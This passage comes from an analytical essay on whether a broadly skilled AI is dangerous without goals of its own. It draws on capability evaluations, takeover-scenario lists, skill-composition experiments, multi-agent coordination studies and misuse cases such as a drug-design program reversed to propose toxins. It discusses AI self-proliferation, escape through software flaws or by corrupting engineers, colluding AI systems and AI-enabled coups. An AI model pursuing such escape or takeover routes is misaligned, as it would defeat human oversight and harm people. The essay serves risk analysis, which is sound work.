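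The passage gives reasons but no measurements, and its example of a dangerous plan already includes bad goals. Bengio and colleagues distinguish skills that make loss of control more likely, such as hacking and deception, from skills that make it more destructive, such as designing biological weapons or controlling robots. Adding skill in weapons design to a model that cannot escape its operators would not make an escape more likely. So the particular skills matter more than their number. Bengio and colleagues suggest choosing a narrow AI's domain so that it has no expertise in persuasion or hacking. They think developers could then be confident that it cannot escape by itself, even if it is superhuman at its job.

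*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* calls the difference between AI and earlier technology "combinatorial". Earlier systems could also learn, plan and act, but a general-purpose model makes these abilities easier to combine. A system can use retrieved information to support a plan, keep earlier results in memory, and use tools to carry out proposed steps in the outside world.

This supports the argument less than the word "combinatorial" suggests. Planning, tools, memory and repeated execution are mostly parts of a deployed system, and a system that only wrote software could have all of them. The analysis comes closer to a claim about breadth when it notes that several moderate abilities may support effective action if a suitable workflow combines them. It then states that none of this establishes an existential outcome. Each step from an ability to a permanent catastrophe would need its own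 evidence, and safeguards such as restricted permissions can block those steps.

### Multiplying the steps

Some simple arithmetic shows why a missing skill could matter so much. Suppose a plan has four necessary steps, each requiring a different skill, and each step succeeds or fails independently of the others. A broad system that succeeds at each step 90 per cent of the time completes the plan with probability

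0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656, or about 66 per cent.

A narrow system that succeeds 90 per cent of the time at one step and 5 per cent of the time at the other three completes it with probability

0.9 × 0.05 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.00011, or about 0.01 per cent.

The broad system is 5,832 times as likely to succeed. All the numbers in this example are invented, but the pattern is general.

| Steps at which the system succeeds 90% of the time (5% at the rest) | Chance of completing the plan |
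|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.2% |
| 3 | 3.6% |
| 4 | 66% |

Perfecting the narrow system's one good skill would raise its chance of success only from 0.011 to 0.013 per cent. Each new skill multiplies the chance by 18, so the last one adds by far the most percentage points. A model with three of the four skills fails 96 per cent of the time, so it could look almost harmless shortly before the fourth made it very dangerous.

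Breadth also raises the chance of completing the plan when average ability stays the same. The narrow system's average success rate across the four steps is 26.25 per cent. A system that succeeded 26.25 per cent of the time at every step would complete the plan 0.47 per cent of the time, about 42 times as often as the narrow system. For a given average, the chance of completing the plan is always highest when the success rates are equal. With a competence threshold of 50 per cent, however, this more dangerous system would have a breadth of zero, which is another reason to look at the whole profile of scores.

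All of this depends on the system getting one attempt at a fixed plan without help. If it could restart the plan after each failure, the narrow system would need about 6,200 attempts for an even chance of success. Retrying only the failed step would help much more. With ten tries at every step, the system would complete the plan 6.5 per cent of the time. With sixty, it would do so 87 per cent of the time, which removes most of the broad system's advantage.

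Real retries rarely work that well. A clerk who has received one clumsy fraudulent message will be more suspicious of the next. A success rate of 5 per cent may also mean that the system always succeeds in the easiest twentieth of cases and never in the others, in which case retrying achieves nothing. And a system has to keep trying after dozens of failures, which requires the same persistence that worries people about systems trained to pursue goals.

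Having more than one route to a harm mostly favours the broad system. If each step of a four-step plan uses one skill, a system with one skill has only one possible sequence, a system with four skills has 4⁴, or 256, and a system with ten has 10,000. Nearly all of these sequences would accomplish nothing, but a system with more of them is more likely to find one that works, and can switch to another if somebody blocks the first. The exception is a harm that a single skill is enough to cause, and any such harm is a counterexample to the premise that narrow systems cannot do the same.

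*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) notes that the user, hired workers or other AI systems can sometimes supply particular capabilities that a system lacks. If the narrow system's user hired three specialists who each succeeded 80 per cent of the time, the plan would work 46 per cent of the time, and the broad system's advantage would fall from a factor of 5,832 to 1.4. But if each specialist also had a 10 per cent chance of going to the police, the plan's success rate would drop to 34 per cent.

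The risk of misuse depends on the combined skills of the person and the model. A diagram in *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, shows these skills as rungs on a ladder. Every actor starts with some rungs, AI can add others, and the remaining gaps separate the actor from the harm. In the four-step example, a group that already has three of the skills succeeds 3.6 per cent of the time, and a narrow model with the fourth skill raises that to 66 per cent. The same model would raise a complete novice's chance only to 0.01 per cent. An unskilled person therefore needs a broad model, though one narrow model may be enough for a skilled group.

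### Published lists of required abilities

Whether a severe harm requires several skills, so that lacking any one would prevent it, depends on the harm. For the most extreme cases, Shevlane and colleagues list nine dangerous capabilities: cyber-offense, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, AI development, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether people are testing it) and self-proliferation. They expect the riskiest scenarios to combine several of these and call for research into which combinations would be most dangerous.

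The nine capabilities on the list overlap a good deal. Self-proliferation, for example, could already combine hacking, persuasion and business. A model might get out through a software flaw or by corrupting an engineer, earn money through online work or ransomware, and rent computers to run more copies. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a benchmark called RepliBench to detect emerging abilities of this kind. Shevlane and colleagues describe long-horizon planning as including planning across many domains, so the ability to link skills is itself on the list. How many skills a harm "requires" therefore depends partly on how finely one divides them.

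TakeOverBench, a website that tracks most of the nine capabilities, lists which of them are required for each of four ways AI might take over. Three of them require several capabilities: seven for the scenario with weapons of mass destruction, six for the one based on persuasion, and three for the one in which AI systems in powerful positions collude. The fourth, in which an AI rapidly improves itself, requires only AI development, perhaps because a system that can build better AI can build whatever other capabilities it lacks.

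The lists are expert judgments about events that have never happened. *Releasing TakeOverBench.com*, by the campaigning organisations PauseAI and the Existential Risk Observatory, acknowledges that such scenarios have received little academic attention and that nobody knows exactly how much of each capability would be dangerous. This uncertainty greatly affects the site's score for planning ability, which is based on the length of task, in hours of expert human work, that a model completes half the time. The site first set 100 per cent at 8 hours. It changed the scale in January 2026 after a commenter objected that METR, which runs the test, used 40 hours as an initial guess at a warning threshold. Claude Opus 4.5's result of roughly 5 hours scores 12 per cent on the new scale and would have scored 60 per cent on the old one.

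A larger problem for the argument is that TakeOverBench tests each capability separately. Its *Benchmarks* gives one test per capability, such as a set of hacking challenges for cyber-offense and RepliBench for self-proliferation, and the best scores come from different models. Several scores were more than a year out of date when the site recorded them. High scores on every test would show that AI systems have the skills, but not that any one system can use them together. Yet TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* claims that such scenarios become possible once AIs have the listed capabilities, which assumes the premise that a system can link them.

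In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, a Scientific American article, Vermeer (2025) reported on his team's study at RAND, an American research institute, of how AI might cause human extinction. The team found that the AI would have to do four things: acquire the objective of causing extinction, gain control of the physical systems that pose the threat, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep going after the people who maintained it were gone. The team concluded, more clearly than other sources with such lists, that the attempt would fail if any of the four were missing.

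The list supports the idea that one missing element can stop a plan, but few of its elements are skills. An objective is a goal, and control over missile launches or chemical factories is an affordance, although an AI might need hacking or persuasion to get it. Carrying on alone would take machines and electricity as well as the ability to run them. Only persuasion and concealment are plainly skills. Google DeepMind (2023), summarizing the work by Shevlane and colleagues, similarly observes that somebody or something still has to use dangerous capabilities to cause harm, through misuse, a failure of alignment or both. RAND's analysis is therefore closer to Carlsmith's view that disaster requires both goals and abilities than to the claim that breadth is dangerous without goals.

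The four requirements may not all be necessary, either. Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* replies that an AI which had already taken control could order some people to kill others, or have a small group make weapons under a pretext, and could take as long as it liked. If that is right, the AI needs no direct control over missiles or factories, and most of the difficulty lies in taking control. The reply gives no evidence that an AI could take control, but it shows that requirements described as necessary are usually necessary only for the routes the researchers considered.

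These lists make it plausible that takeover and extinction would require several abilities, but they provide much less evidence about smaller disasters. They are also weak evidence that a plan would fail if the model lacked any one of these abilities, because many of them can come from outside the model.

### Can models put skills together?

Researchers have tested the premise that a model can combine its skills more than any of the argument's other premises. In an early test, *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) listed 101 language skills, such as metaphor and particular forms of logical argument, and 100 fairly rare topics, such as sewing. They picked several skills and a topic at random and asked a model for a few sentences on the topic that used all the skills. For example, they asked GPT-4 for three sentences about duelling that showed self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical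 syllogism and some everyday physics. GPT-4 wrote as a duellist who said that victory was as certain as an object falling to the ground and that only uneven terrain could cause a loss. It used four sentences, but corrected this when asked to check its answer.

Choosing the skills and topic at random makes it hard for a model to succeed by repeating memorized text. There are about 79 million ways to choose five skills from 101, and varying the topic multiplies that number by 100. Most models at the time struggled to combine even three skills. GPT-4 did reasonably well with five, and Yu and colleagues estimated that at least a third of its correct answers combined skills and a topic that had never appeared together in its training text. For six skills, they estimated that more than half did.

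Skill-Mix is good evidence that models can use familiar skills in unfamiliar combinations, and models have improved a great deal since 2023. But the skills it tests are all ways of using language, and they only have to appear together in a short text. In a plan, each step has to work with whatever the previous step produced.

*Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested that kind of dependence. A model might receive the list [1, 2, 3] and have to insert 4 at position 2, delete the item at position 0 and insert 5 at position 1, counting positions from zero. The correct result is [2, 5, 4, 3], and a mistake in one step carries into the steps after it. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train one copy of a model on single operations and another on sequences of operations. Both copies trained for the same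 number of steps and were rewarded only for a correct final answer. The training problems had lengths of 5 to 10, and the test problems had lengths of up to 30.

The copy that practised single operations often got better at them. But on sequences that mixed insertions and deletions, it did little or no better than the original model, even when the sequences switched between the two skills more often. The copy that practised sequences got much better at sequences and was about as good as the other copy at single operations. The gap between the copies was widest on problems that split into branches whose results the model had to combine at the end. All versions were nearly perfect at the separate operations, but on longer problems the accuracy of the copy that had practised them separately fell almost to zero. The copy that had practised sequences did much better, although its accuracy also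 fell quickly as the problems grew.

He and colleagues give two reasons. Errors accumulate over a sequence, and a model partway through one faces situations it may never have encountered in single operations. Their models had only 4 to 8 billion parameters, and they deliberately excluded models with heavy training in reasoning, so the results don't establish limits on the largest models. They do show that a system can have every skill a task requires and still fail at it.

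*OMEGA* (2025) found a similar result in mathematics. Reinforcement learning on separate skills often raised models' accuracy on those skills above 69 per cent, but in almost every case models that had mastered two skills failed on problems that needed both.

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, reached a more optimistic conclusion about what models can learn. They tested whether a model that can apply two text-transforming functions separately can also apply one to the result of the other. Reinforcement learning on such combinations taught models to do this, which Yuan and colleagues count as a new skill. The ability also carried over to a second task in which the models had never practised combinations with reinforcement learning, provided they already knew that task's basic skills. Training models to predict the next piece of text in the same data produced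 neither result.

The disagreement is partly about how much help a model needs to start. *OMEGA* withheld practice on combinations, as He and colleagues did for one of their two copies, while Yuan and colleagues supplied it. *Select and Improve* (2026) also gave models this practice, rewarding them for solving chains of three to five algebra problems, but they improved only if their earlier training had included worked examples of two-part chains. Models that had the separate skills but had not seen such examples did not improve at all. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with the findings of Yuan and colleagues but does not resolve the conflict.

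Learning to combine two steps seems to make longer chains easier for a model. In *Composition-RL* (2026), training on two-part problems raised accuracy on three-part problems from 40 to 69 per cent for a model with 4 billion parameters, and from 58 to 78 per cent for one with 30 billion. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) reports that models trained on puzzles that involve combining given numbers to reach a target could solve versions with more numbers and with arrangements of steps that were not in their training. The models remained unreliable on some arrangements, even when the number of levels was the same.

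### Long chains and distant skills

Park and colleagues warn that researchers often confuse combining skills with handling longer problems. The same caution applies to the most realistic evidence, which comes from computer security. AISI tested how well seven language models could carry out extended attacks on two simulated networks, called cyber ranges. In a simulated 32-step network attack, the reported rate of full completion was 3 in 10 attempts, and later 6 in 10.

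Completing 32 dependent steps even occasionally requires a very low rate of uncorrected error. If every step were necessary and equally difficult, and the model had one try at each, it would need a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step to finish 3 attempts in 10, and 98.4 per cent to finish 6 in 10. A small gain in reliability can therefore double the completion rate. Ten attempts is a very small sample, though, and a gap at least this wide in either direction would appear about a quarter of the time even if the true completion rate had not changed.

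The range result shows that a model can sustain a long plan in a setting that resembles a real crime. It provides less evidence about breadth, because all the steps belong to computer intrusion. Intrusion involves several skills, so the attack would count as a combination if tasks were grouped finely enough. But a system that could only break into networks might complete it just as well.

The other experiments also stay within a single field. He and colleagues used operations on data, *OMEGA* and *Composition-RL* used problems with checkable answers, and Park and colleagues used one puzzle. Skill-Mix draws on logic, rhetoric and reasoning about other minds, but only in writing. Yuan and colleagues came closest to a test across domains. They found that the ability to combine skills transferred from one task to another, but the model did not have to use both tasks' skills in one plan. None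 of these experiments required the sort of plan the argument is about, in which a model deceives a person, uses what it learns to enter a computer system, and then uses what it finds there to deceive somebody else.

### Where the linking comes from

A model can have several skills and still fail to combine them in one plan. *Can Language Models Compose Skills In-Context?* (2025) finds that success depends on recognising that a task combines simpler ones and on matching the right skill to each step. Developers cannot train a model on every combination, because the number grows exponentially with the number of steps, so the model also has to learn how to combine skills. A model that has learned this may still not use its full ability, since Everitt and colleagues found that models often use a skill less fully when it is one part of a larger task.

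Evidence about how models learn to combine skills makes it harder to treat breadth as a separate source of danger. In the experiments of He and colleagues, both copies of the model learned the separate skills, and the difference between them came from practice on whole tasks with a reward for the final result. Yuan and colleagues found that reward-based training taught models to combine functions, while text prediction on the same data did not. He and colleagues also trained a model to imitate worked solutions, which did well on problems of the size it had practised but much worse on larger ones, where reinforcement learning worked better. In each case the more successful training rewarded outcomes on tasks with several steps, and people suspect that this kind of training produces goal pursuit.

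If models learned to combine their skills only through training that also made them likely to pursue goals, a broad model without that training would score well on the relevant skills but be poor at combining them. The danger would then come from breadth together with trained goal pursuit, and the argument would give little support to the claim that breadth is dangerous on its own.

The evidence does not show that combining skills makes new harmful strategies possible. *Skill Neologisms* (2026) taught a small language model two forms of logical argument separately, giving each its own new token, in effect an invented word. The model could then use both in one short text with high accuracy, although it had never practised them together. So a model can combine at least some skills without training on combined tasks, though these skills only had to appear side by side. A person misusing a model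 can also combine its skills, one request at a time, so the model may need only the separate skills. Learning to keep track of a list through ten operations is also very different from learning to pursue an outcome against people's wishes, even if the same training method could produce both.

It therefore matters how far the ability to link skills transfers. If Yuan and colleagues' result held well beyond functions on text, a model that learned to connect steps while repairing software could connect any other skills it had. Each new skill would be available for harmful plans as soon as the model learned it, which is close to what people who fear breadth expect. If the pattern that He and colleagues found held instead, a developer could teach a model many skills but withhold the practice it needs to combine them. Neither group tested skills as far apart as persuasion and computer intrusion,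 where the two possibilities would differ most.

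## Whether narrow systems can do the same harm, alone or together

The argument's last premise is that no narrow system can carry out a plan that takes several skills. For one system working without help, this is true almost by definition, because a system with all those skills would hardly be narrow. But the premise matters only if the same harm can't happen another way. Narrow systems could still cause it if one skill is enough, if people supply the other skills, or if several narrow systems together have all the skills the plan needs.

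### A drug-design program with its aim reversed

In 2020, the organisers of a conference on chemical and biological weapons invited Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, an American company that looks for treatments for rare diseases, to speak about how people might misuse drug-design software. The company's own program normally avoids toxic molecules. Its staff changed it to favour them and left it running overnight. According to Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, it proposed 40,000 substances in less than six hours on a 2015 Mac. They included known chemical weapons and many new molecules that the program predicted would be more toxic than an established nerve agent.

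The program is about as narrow as an AI system can be, yet it produced an alarming list of molecules in one night. But nobody made any of them, as King's College London's *Artificial intelligence could be repurposed to create new biochemical weapons* (2022) points out. The team deliberately left the toxicity predictions untested, so some may be wrong. The program could not obtain materials, make a substance or deliver it to anyone, and it searched for poisons only because people had changed its aim.

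Experts disagreed about how much such a list would help. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies biodefence at George Mason University, told Scientific American that past weapons programmes had repeatedly failed to turn theory into working weapons. Elana Fertig of Johns Hopkins University thought that generating candidates so quickly could still help people make weapons faster. Both could be right, because a list might save time for a group that can already do everything else. For anyone else, choosing a substance was probably never the main obstacle, since they could already choose a known chemical weapon.

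So a narrow system can be dangerous when skilled people use it, for reasons unrelated to its breadth. The case does not contradict the premise, because people would have to carry out nearly all of the plan.

### Persuasion tools

Persuasion can do harm directly, through the people it reaches, whereas a list of molecules does nothing until somebody makes one. In *Persuasion Tools*, an essay he labelled speculation, Kokotajlo (2020) considered what would happen if AI became good at persuasion well before it became generally capable. His examples include programs that work out which political messages succeed, feeds that choose what people read, chatbots, and "coaches" that follow a conversation and tell the user what to say next. He expected ideological movements to use these tools on outsiders and on their own members, whose beliefs would harden. Movements with more money and data would have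 better tools, so the world might end up with fewer, more powerful ideologies.

None of this requires a difficult plan with many steps. Kokotajlo thought that even a small improvement in persuasion could matter a great deal across a whole society. He expected public reasoning to worsen gradually while defences also improved, but worried that a society that reasoned worse would be slower to notice other dangers. He gave a 5 per cent chance that this problem was more important than AI alignment, which means making AI systems do what people intend.

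The essay's subtitle raised the possibility of an "AI takeover without AGI or agency". A reader objected that the essay described people gaining power over other people, and Kokotajlo agreed that this part of the title was a mistake. He still thought a movement taking over the world with the help of persuasion tools could count as an odd kind of AI takeover, even though the AI would be neither an agent nor generally intelligent. In that case, people would do the planning and the tools would keep them committed to it.

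Persuasion is one skill that might do serious harm if used on a very large scale. But the essay gives no measurements of how much persuasive tools change people's minds, and persuasion may require more breadth than it seems to. A program that only ranks news items is clearly narrow, but a chatbot that can argue with anybody about anything has to know a lot about the world and about people. The most persuasive tools may therefore be general-purpose models that companies sell for one job.

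### Patchwork AGI

In both cases, people supply what the narrow system lacks, but other AI systems might do so instead. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, a Google DeepMind paper, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) argue that general intelligence may first appear in a network of agents, none of which has it alone. They call this patchwork AGI. The agents have different skills and affordances, and they pass each task to the one that can do it best. The idea is close to Drexler's picture of many bounded services, but the paper is mainly about how to keep the whole network safe.

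Their example is a financial report that a group of agents can produce, although no single member can. Agent A coordinates the work and asks Agent B, which can search, for market news and company filings. Agent C, which specialises in reading documents, extracts figures such as revenue and net income from the filings. Agent D, which can run code, uses the figures and the news to analyse trends. Agent A then combines the results in a summary.

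Agent A does more than write the final summary. It has to know that the trend analysis needs figures, that the figures are in the filings, and which agent can extract them. It also has to recognise whether the results fit together. A single model needs much the same ability to combine its own skills, so dividing a plan among specialists shifts the need for that ability to the coordinator rather than removing it.

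A coordinator that could do this for many kinds of task would be fairly broad itself. The agents in the example also differ partly in their tools, since B has a search engine and D can run programs. If all four were copies of one language model, the group would be a general-purpose model with its tools divided among the copies. The example makes it plausible that a group can do what no member can, but it does not show whether every member, including the coordinator, could be narrow.

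Tomašev and colleagues think a network might work without a central coordinator. Agents could find each other through directories and borrow or buy the skills they lack, using the standard agent communication protocols that companies have begun to publish. People could fill the remaining gaps by doing small specialised jobs, while the agents set the objectives. Cost is the main reason to expect such networks, because a company gains little by paying for the most capable model if a cheaper specialist is good enough.

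A network of this kind might become generally capable without anyone noticing. A laboratory can test a single model before releasing it, but a network that grows out of many companies' products has no release date. Its abilities could also jump if someone introduced a better way of assigning tasks, even if every agent stayed the same. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve alone. They were writing about a possible future and did not build or measure such a network.

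### A coder and a writer

In *Organizing Intelligence*, Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) use a small numerical example to explain why specialists gain so much from working together. Their economic model covers companies and wages, and they stress that its scenarios are not forecasts. The model doesn't cover plans to cause harm, so applying it to such plans is an analogy.

Each worker in the example has a score for coding and a score for writing. A coder has (9, 1) and a writer has (1, 9). The model combines two skills, a and b, into one measure of competence by taking their harmonic mean:

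competence = 2 / (1/a + 1/b).

The coder's harmonic mean is 2/(1/9 + 1/1), or 1.8, and the writer's is the same. The ordinary average of 9 and 1 is 5, but the harmonic mean stays close to the lower number. This suits work in which one badly done part holds back the whole, such as a good program with instructions that nobody can follow.

The model calculates a team's competence from its members' average skills. A team with equal numbers of coders and writers averages (5, 5), so its competence is 2/(1/5 + 1/5), or 5. This is nearly three times the competence of any member, although no member's skills have improved.

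| Workers | Average coding skill | Average writing skill | Competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coders only | 9 | 1 | 1.8 |
| Three coders and one writer | 7 | 3 | 4.2 |
| Equal numbers of each | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| All-rounders who match each specialist | 9 | 9 | 9 |

The first row is the same for any number of coders, because even a thousand copies of a system with one strong skill average (9, 1). Running more copies of a narrow system therefore does not make up for a missing skill, whereas having one writer among four workers more than doubles the score. If the analogy holds, a group that lacks one ability gains far more from a single narrow system with that ability than from more systems with the abilities it already has.

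A single worker with skills of (5, 5) would also score 5. On competence alone, a balanced team of specialists is as good as a moderate all-rounder, but well behind an all-rounder who codes as well as the coder and writes as well as the writer. Whether a team of narrow systems can match a broad model therefore depends on how the broad model compares with each specialist in that specialist's field. Specialists can be far ahead, as AlphaFold and chess programs are.

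The example also gives every worker a score for coordination, which determines how well output holds up as a team grows. Larger teams divide the work more finely, but their members have to keep track of more colleagues. If the team's average coordination score is c, output per worker is highest when the team has

1.75 / (1 − c) − 1

members. Coders and writers score 0.75 for coordination, so their best team has six. Imas and colleagues then introduce coordinators, who score only 1 at both coding and writing but 0.97 at coordination. Alone, a coordinator is the least competent worker in the economy. But adding one to each of two six-person teams raises their total output from 165.3 to 182.0, or about 10 per cent.

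If groups of AI systems behave similarly, testing each member alone could be misleading. The coordinator would come last on every test of task skill, and an evaluator might judge it harmless even though it made the other members more productive. At a coordination score above 1, the formula gives no best team size, and output per worker keeps rising as the team grows. Imas and colleagues consider it an open empirical question whether AI systems will score that high.

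### What it costs to coordinate AI agents

Current systems seem to be far from that point. Imas and colleagues, citing a 2025 study by Cemri and colleagues, note that teams of language models fail on 41 to 87 per cent of tasks across a range of benchmarks. They attribute this to misalignment between agents, context lost in handoffs, and poor checking of results. If most of those failures came from coordination, a team of narrow systems would be a very poor substitute for one broad model.

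The study's own breakdown of failures supports a weaker conclusion. A later paper, *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), attributes 41.77 per cent of the failures to specification, such as ambiguous prompts and badly defined roles, 36.94 per cent to misalignment between agents, and 21.30 per cent to checking. An ambiguous prompt can make a single model fail too, so the overall failure rate does not measure how often coordination causes failure. Better models alone may not solve the problem. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that Cemri and colleagues, whose study collected more than 1,600 annotated runs, expected some failures to persist unless developers also organised the agents better.

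*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams more directly. It tested 260 combinations of model, task and team structure, using models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Single agents and teams had the same prompts, tools and computing budget. In some teams the agents worked separately and the system pooled their results. In others they talked to each other, reported to a coordinator, or both.

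On a planning task based on a game, every kind of team did 39 to 70 per cent worse than a single agent. Kim and colleagues attribute this to coordination overhead. A single agent keeps everything that has happened in one continuous record, while a team has to compress what each member knows into messages, which lose information and use up some of the available computation. Teams also amplified errors, by the researchers' measure, by a factor of 17.2 when agents worked separately and 4.4 when a coordinator checked their work.

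Imas and colleagues cite the losses on planning and the figure of 17.2, but not the finding that a team with a coordinator did 80.8 per cent better than a single agent on financial analysis. That kind of work, which is also the kind in Tomašev and colleagues' example, divides neatly into parts that different agents can do at the same time. So whether coordination helps or hurts, and by how much, depends heavily on the task. A theft in which each step depends on what the thief found in the previous one looks more like the planning task, while collecting information about a hundred possible victims looks more like the financial one. A harmful plan may well include both kinds of work.

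These results are also weaker evidence about narrow systems than they seem, because all the agents ran on general-purpose language models. Kim and colleagues measured what happens when several agents share a job that one of them could attempt alone, and found that extra agents tended to reduce performance once a single agent got more than about 45 per cent of a task right. A specialist facing a plan that needs three skills it lacks would start close to zero, with little to lose and much to gain from help. The figures are also hard to apply to other tasks, because the statistical model behind them explains only about 37 per cent of the variation in performance, although it correctly predicted the best team structure for 87 per cent of the combinations that the researchers had held back to test it.

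A team of different models may have particular trouble communicating. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) had groups of openly available models debate questions in medicine, finance, ethics, coding and other subjects. Of 7,300 attempts, 3,543 ended with a wrong answer. Mixed teams had more communication failures than teams of identical models, but identical models more often failed to recover from a mistake, perhaps because they had the same blind spots and so left shared assumptions unchallenged.

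Successful debates differed from failed ones in how often agents recovered from mistakes, rather than in whether they made any. Pitre and colleagues found at least one error in 91.2 per cent of the successful debates they sampled. Agents failed to recover from an error in 37 per cent of successful debates and 94 per cent of failed ones. Increasing a team from three members to seven did not significantly reduce its failures, whereas letting agents look up evidence cut the failure rate on two sets of questions from 74.6 to 36.4 per cent. Every agent in these debates answered the same question, so the debates did not test a division of labour between specialists. But the results suggest that a group needs some way to catch its own errors, and that adding members does not provide one.

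### What one broad model still adds

Even if handoffs often failed, a group of specialists would be far more capable than any one of them. In the invented four-step plan from earlier, the broad system succeeded 66 per cent of the time and the lone specialist 0.01 per cent. Four specialists, each as good as the broad system at one step, would need three handoffs. If each handoff worked 90 per cent of the time, the group would succeed 48 per cent of the time. If half of all handoffs failed, it would still succeed 8 per cent of the time, which is more than 700 times as often as the lone specialist. The broad system would succeed about eight times as often as that group, so in this example its relative advantage over the group is much smaller than the group's advantage over a lone specialist.

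The clearest advantage of a single broad model is that it avoids those handoffs. It also keeps details that a message between agents would leave out. For example, a clerk's odd remark in the first conversation may turn out to matter at the third step, and a model that took part in that conversation can go back to it, unlike a specialist that received only a summary.

With a general-purpose model, a criminal gets all the skills in one product. With narrow systems, someone has to find or build a separate one for each skill, connect them, and replace any that proves inadequate. Some are easy to find, such as software that translates or reads documents. A narrow system that was good at deceiving people would likely be harder to find because it would have few legitimate buyers, although a sales tool might come close.

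Broad and narrow models are both easy to copy, but copies of a broad model are more useful. Imas and colleagues point out that copies of one model have identical weights and can pass on their complete working state, including everything they have read and worked out. Each copy of a broad model can therefore take over any part of a plan, while copies of a specialist can only do more of the same job. The advantage has limits, since copies also share their weaknesses, and in the economic model a team of varied humans can outperform AI that is more capable than the average human.

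The effect on visibility is less certain. Work that passes between systems creates messages that an operator can record and check, and a person at any of the companies involved may notice something wrong. Tomašev and colleagues suggest barriers between groups of agents, so that an agent that runs code, for example, could reach one that handles data only through a monitored gateway. They think a network might be easier to govern than a single AGI for these reasons. But an operator who keeps no records gets none of these benefits, and outputs that are safe separately can be harmful together. Tomašev and colleagues also warn that it is hard to trace responsibility when many agents contribute to one result.

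As a claim about what is possible, then, the premise is probably false. A narrow system can help skilled people do serious harm, and the evidence doesn't rule out a group of narrow systems that covers every step of a plan. A broad model can still do the same work with less setup and, where someone is watching the handoffs, fewer chances for them to notice. The size of that advantage is unknown because none of these experiments compared a broad model with a group of truly narrow systems on the same job.

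A broad system's advantage over narrow ones is likely to be smaller for misuse than for loss of control. A criminal can link the steps of a plan, so the tools don't need to be broad. If narrow systems escaped human control together, some part of the group would have to link the steps, and it would need a broad enough understanding to keep the whole plan on course. The group would therefore probably need at least one member that was not very narrow.

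## Broad models under the direction of harmful people

A criminal who lacks some of the skills a plan requires can recruit people who have them, but recruits can refuse, bungle the job or go to the police. A broad model could take their place, and it would need no aims of its own, because its user would supply the aim and the plan. This is the strongest argument that breadth is dangerous even without goal-directedness.

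### A paperclip machine with an ambitious owner

In a thought experiment by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, an AI with the single goal of making paperclips becomes so capable that it turns everything within reach, including people, into paperclips. Suppose instead that the AI has no goal of its own. It solves any problem its owner sets, but it makes no long-term plans and doesn't understand power. The owner, who wants to rule the world, breaks his plan into problems the AI can solve, decides when to act and when to wait, hides the work from the authorities, and runs more copies as his resources grow. If he succeeds, everybody else permanently loses any say in the future. The disaster Carlsmith describes requires an AI with advanced capability, agentic planning and strategic awareness, but here the AI has only the capability, and its owner provides the planning and awareness.

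The story doesn't yet show that breadth matters. A machine that was superb only at making paperclips could at most make its owner a rich manufacturer. Even a more useful machine could be narrow if its owner had capable people to do everything else, but breadth becomes important when he has no staff. Stuxnet, the computer program that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, was an extremely narrow weapon with no goals, and the people behind it supplied years of planning and detailed intelligence.

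### Is the owner's agency enough?

One objection is that this scenario only moves the agency from the machine to its owner. Together they can plan, understand power and take it, so they meet all of Carlsmith's conditions, and the catastrophe still comes from an agent. Defenders of the argument can reply that where the agency lies determines which safeguards apply. Police, courts and rules about who may use a model can stop a person, whereas the people who train a model have to deal with any dangerous goals it develops. A person who directs an AI also leaves traces, such as payments and messages, and can supervise only a limited number of systems at once.

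The reply succeeds on the relevant point, because the claim about breadth concerns the model, and removing all goal pursuit from this machine would not make it safe in its owner's hands. But the reply gives up any suggestion that a catastrophe needs no agent. The traces that misuse leaves and the limits on the owner's attention are also reasons to think that misuse is easier to stop than an AI acting alone. The owner could get around those limits by letting the machine plan and check its own work, but it would then have to pursue his aim persistently and would no longer be a clear example of a system without goal-directedness.

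Supporters of the argument also expect this danger to arrive sooner than an AI takeover, because a machine that needs direction should be easier to build than one that doesn't. The gap may be short, since companies already sell agents that plan and carry out long tasks.

### Is this ordinary dual-use risk?

Sceptics may see the owner and his machine as a familiar "dual-use" problem, since people can turn many useful technologies to harmful ends, including nuclear power and research on pathogens. The usual reply is that AI has a much wider range of uses than those technologies, costs almost nothing to copy and keeps improving. Of these three features, only the range of uses distinguishes broad models from narrow ones. The drug-design program that proposed toxic molecules was also software that somebody could copy and improve. Some older things have a wide range of uses too. A general-purpose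 computer can run any program, and money can hire almost any specialist.

A rich person can already command a very wide range of skills by hiring specialists, but can't be sure that they will obey or keep quiet. A broad model is more dangerous than a hired staff to the extent that it would do jobs that people would refuse or report. Companies also train models to refuse harmful requests, so the added danger depends largely on how well those refusals hold up against a determined user.

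Training a model to do what its user intends would not help when the user intends harm. Nielsen thinks much alignment research speeds progress toward catastrophic capabilities without making the world less vulnerable to dangerous technologies. He also thinks many people wrongly dismiss existential risk because they find it implausible that an AI would escape control.

### What a coup needs people for

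*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, applies this kind of reasoning to the seizure of a state. Even dictators depend on other people, which spreads power through a society. Forethought argues that sufficiently advanced AI could end this dependence, so that a head of state, a military official or the head of an AI company could seize power with very few or no supporters. The table, based on Forethought's account, lists the people such a leader needs today.

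| People a coup leader needs today | What AI would have to do in their place | How those people can obstruct a coup |
|---|---|---|
| Soldiers | Operate weapons and military robots | Refuse orders |
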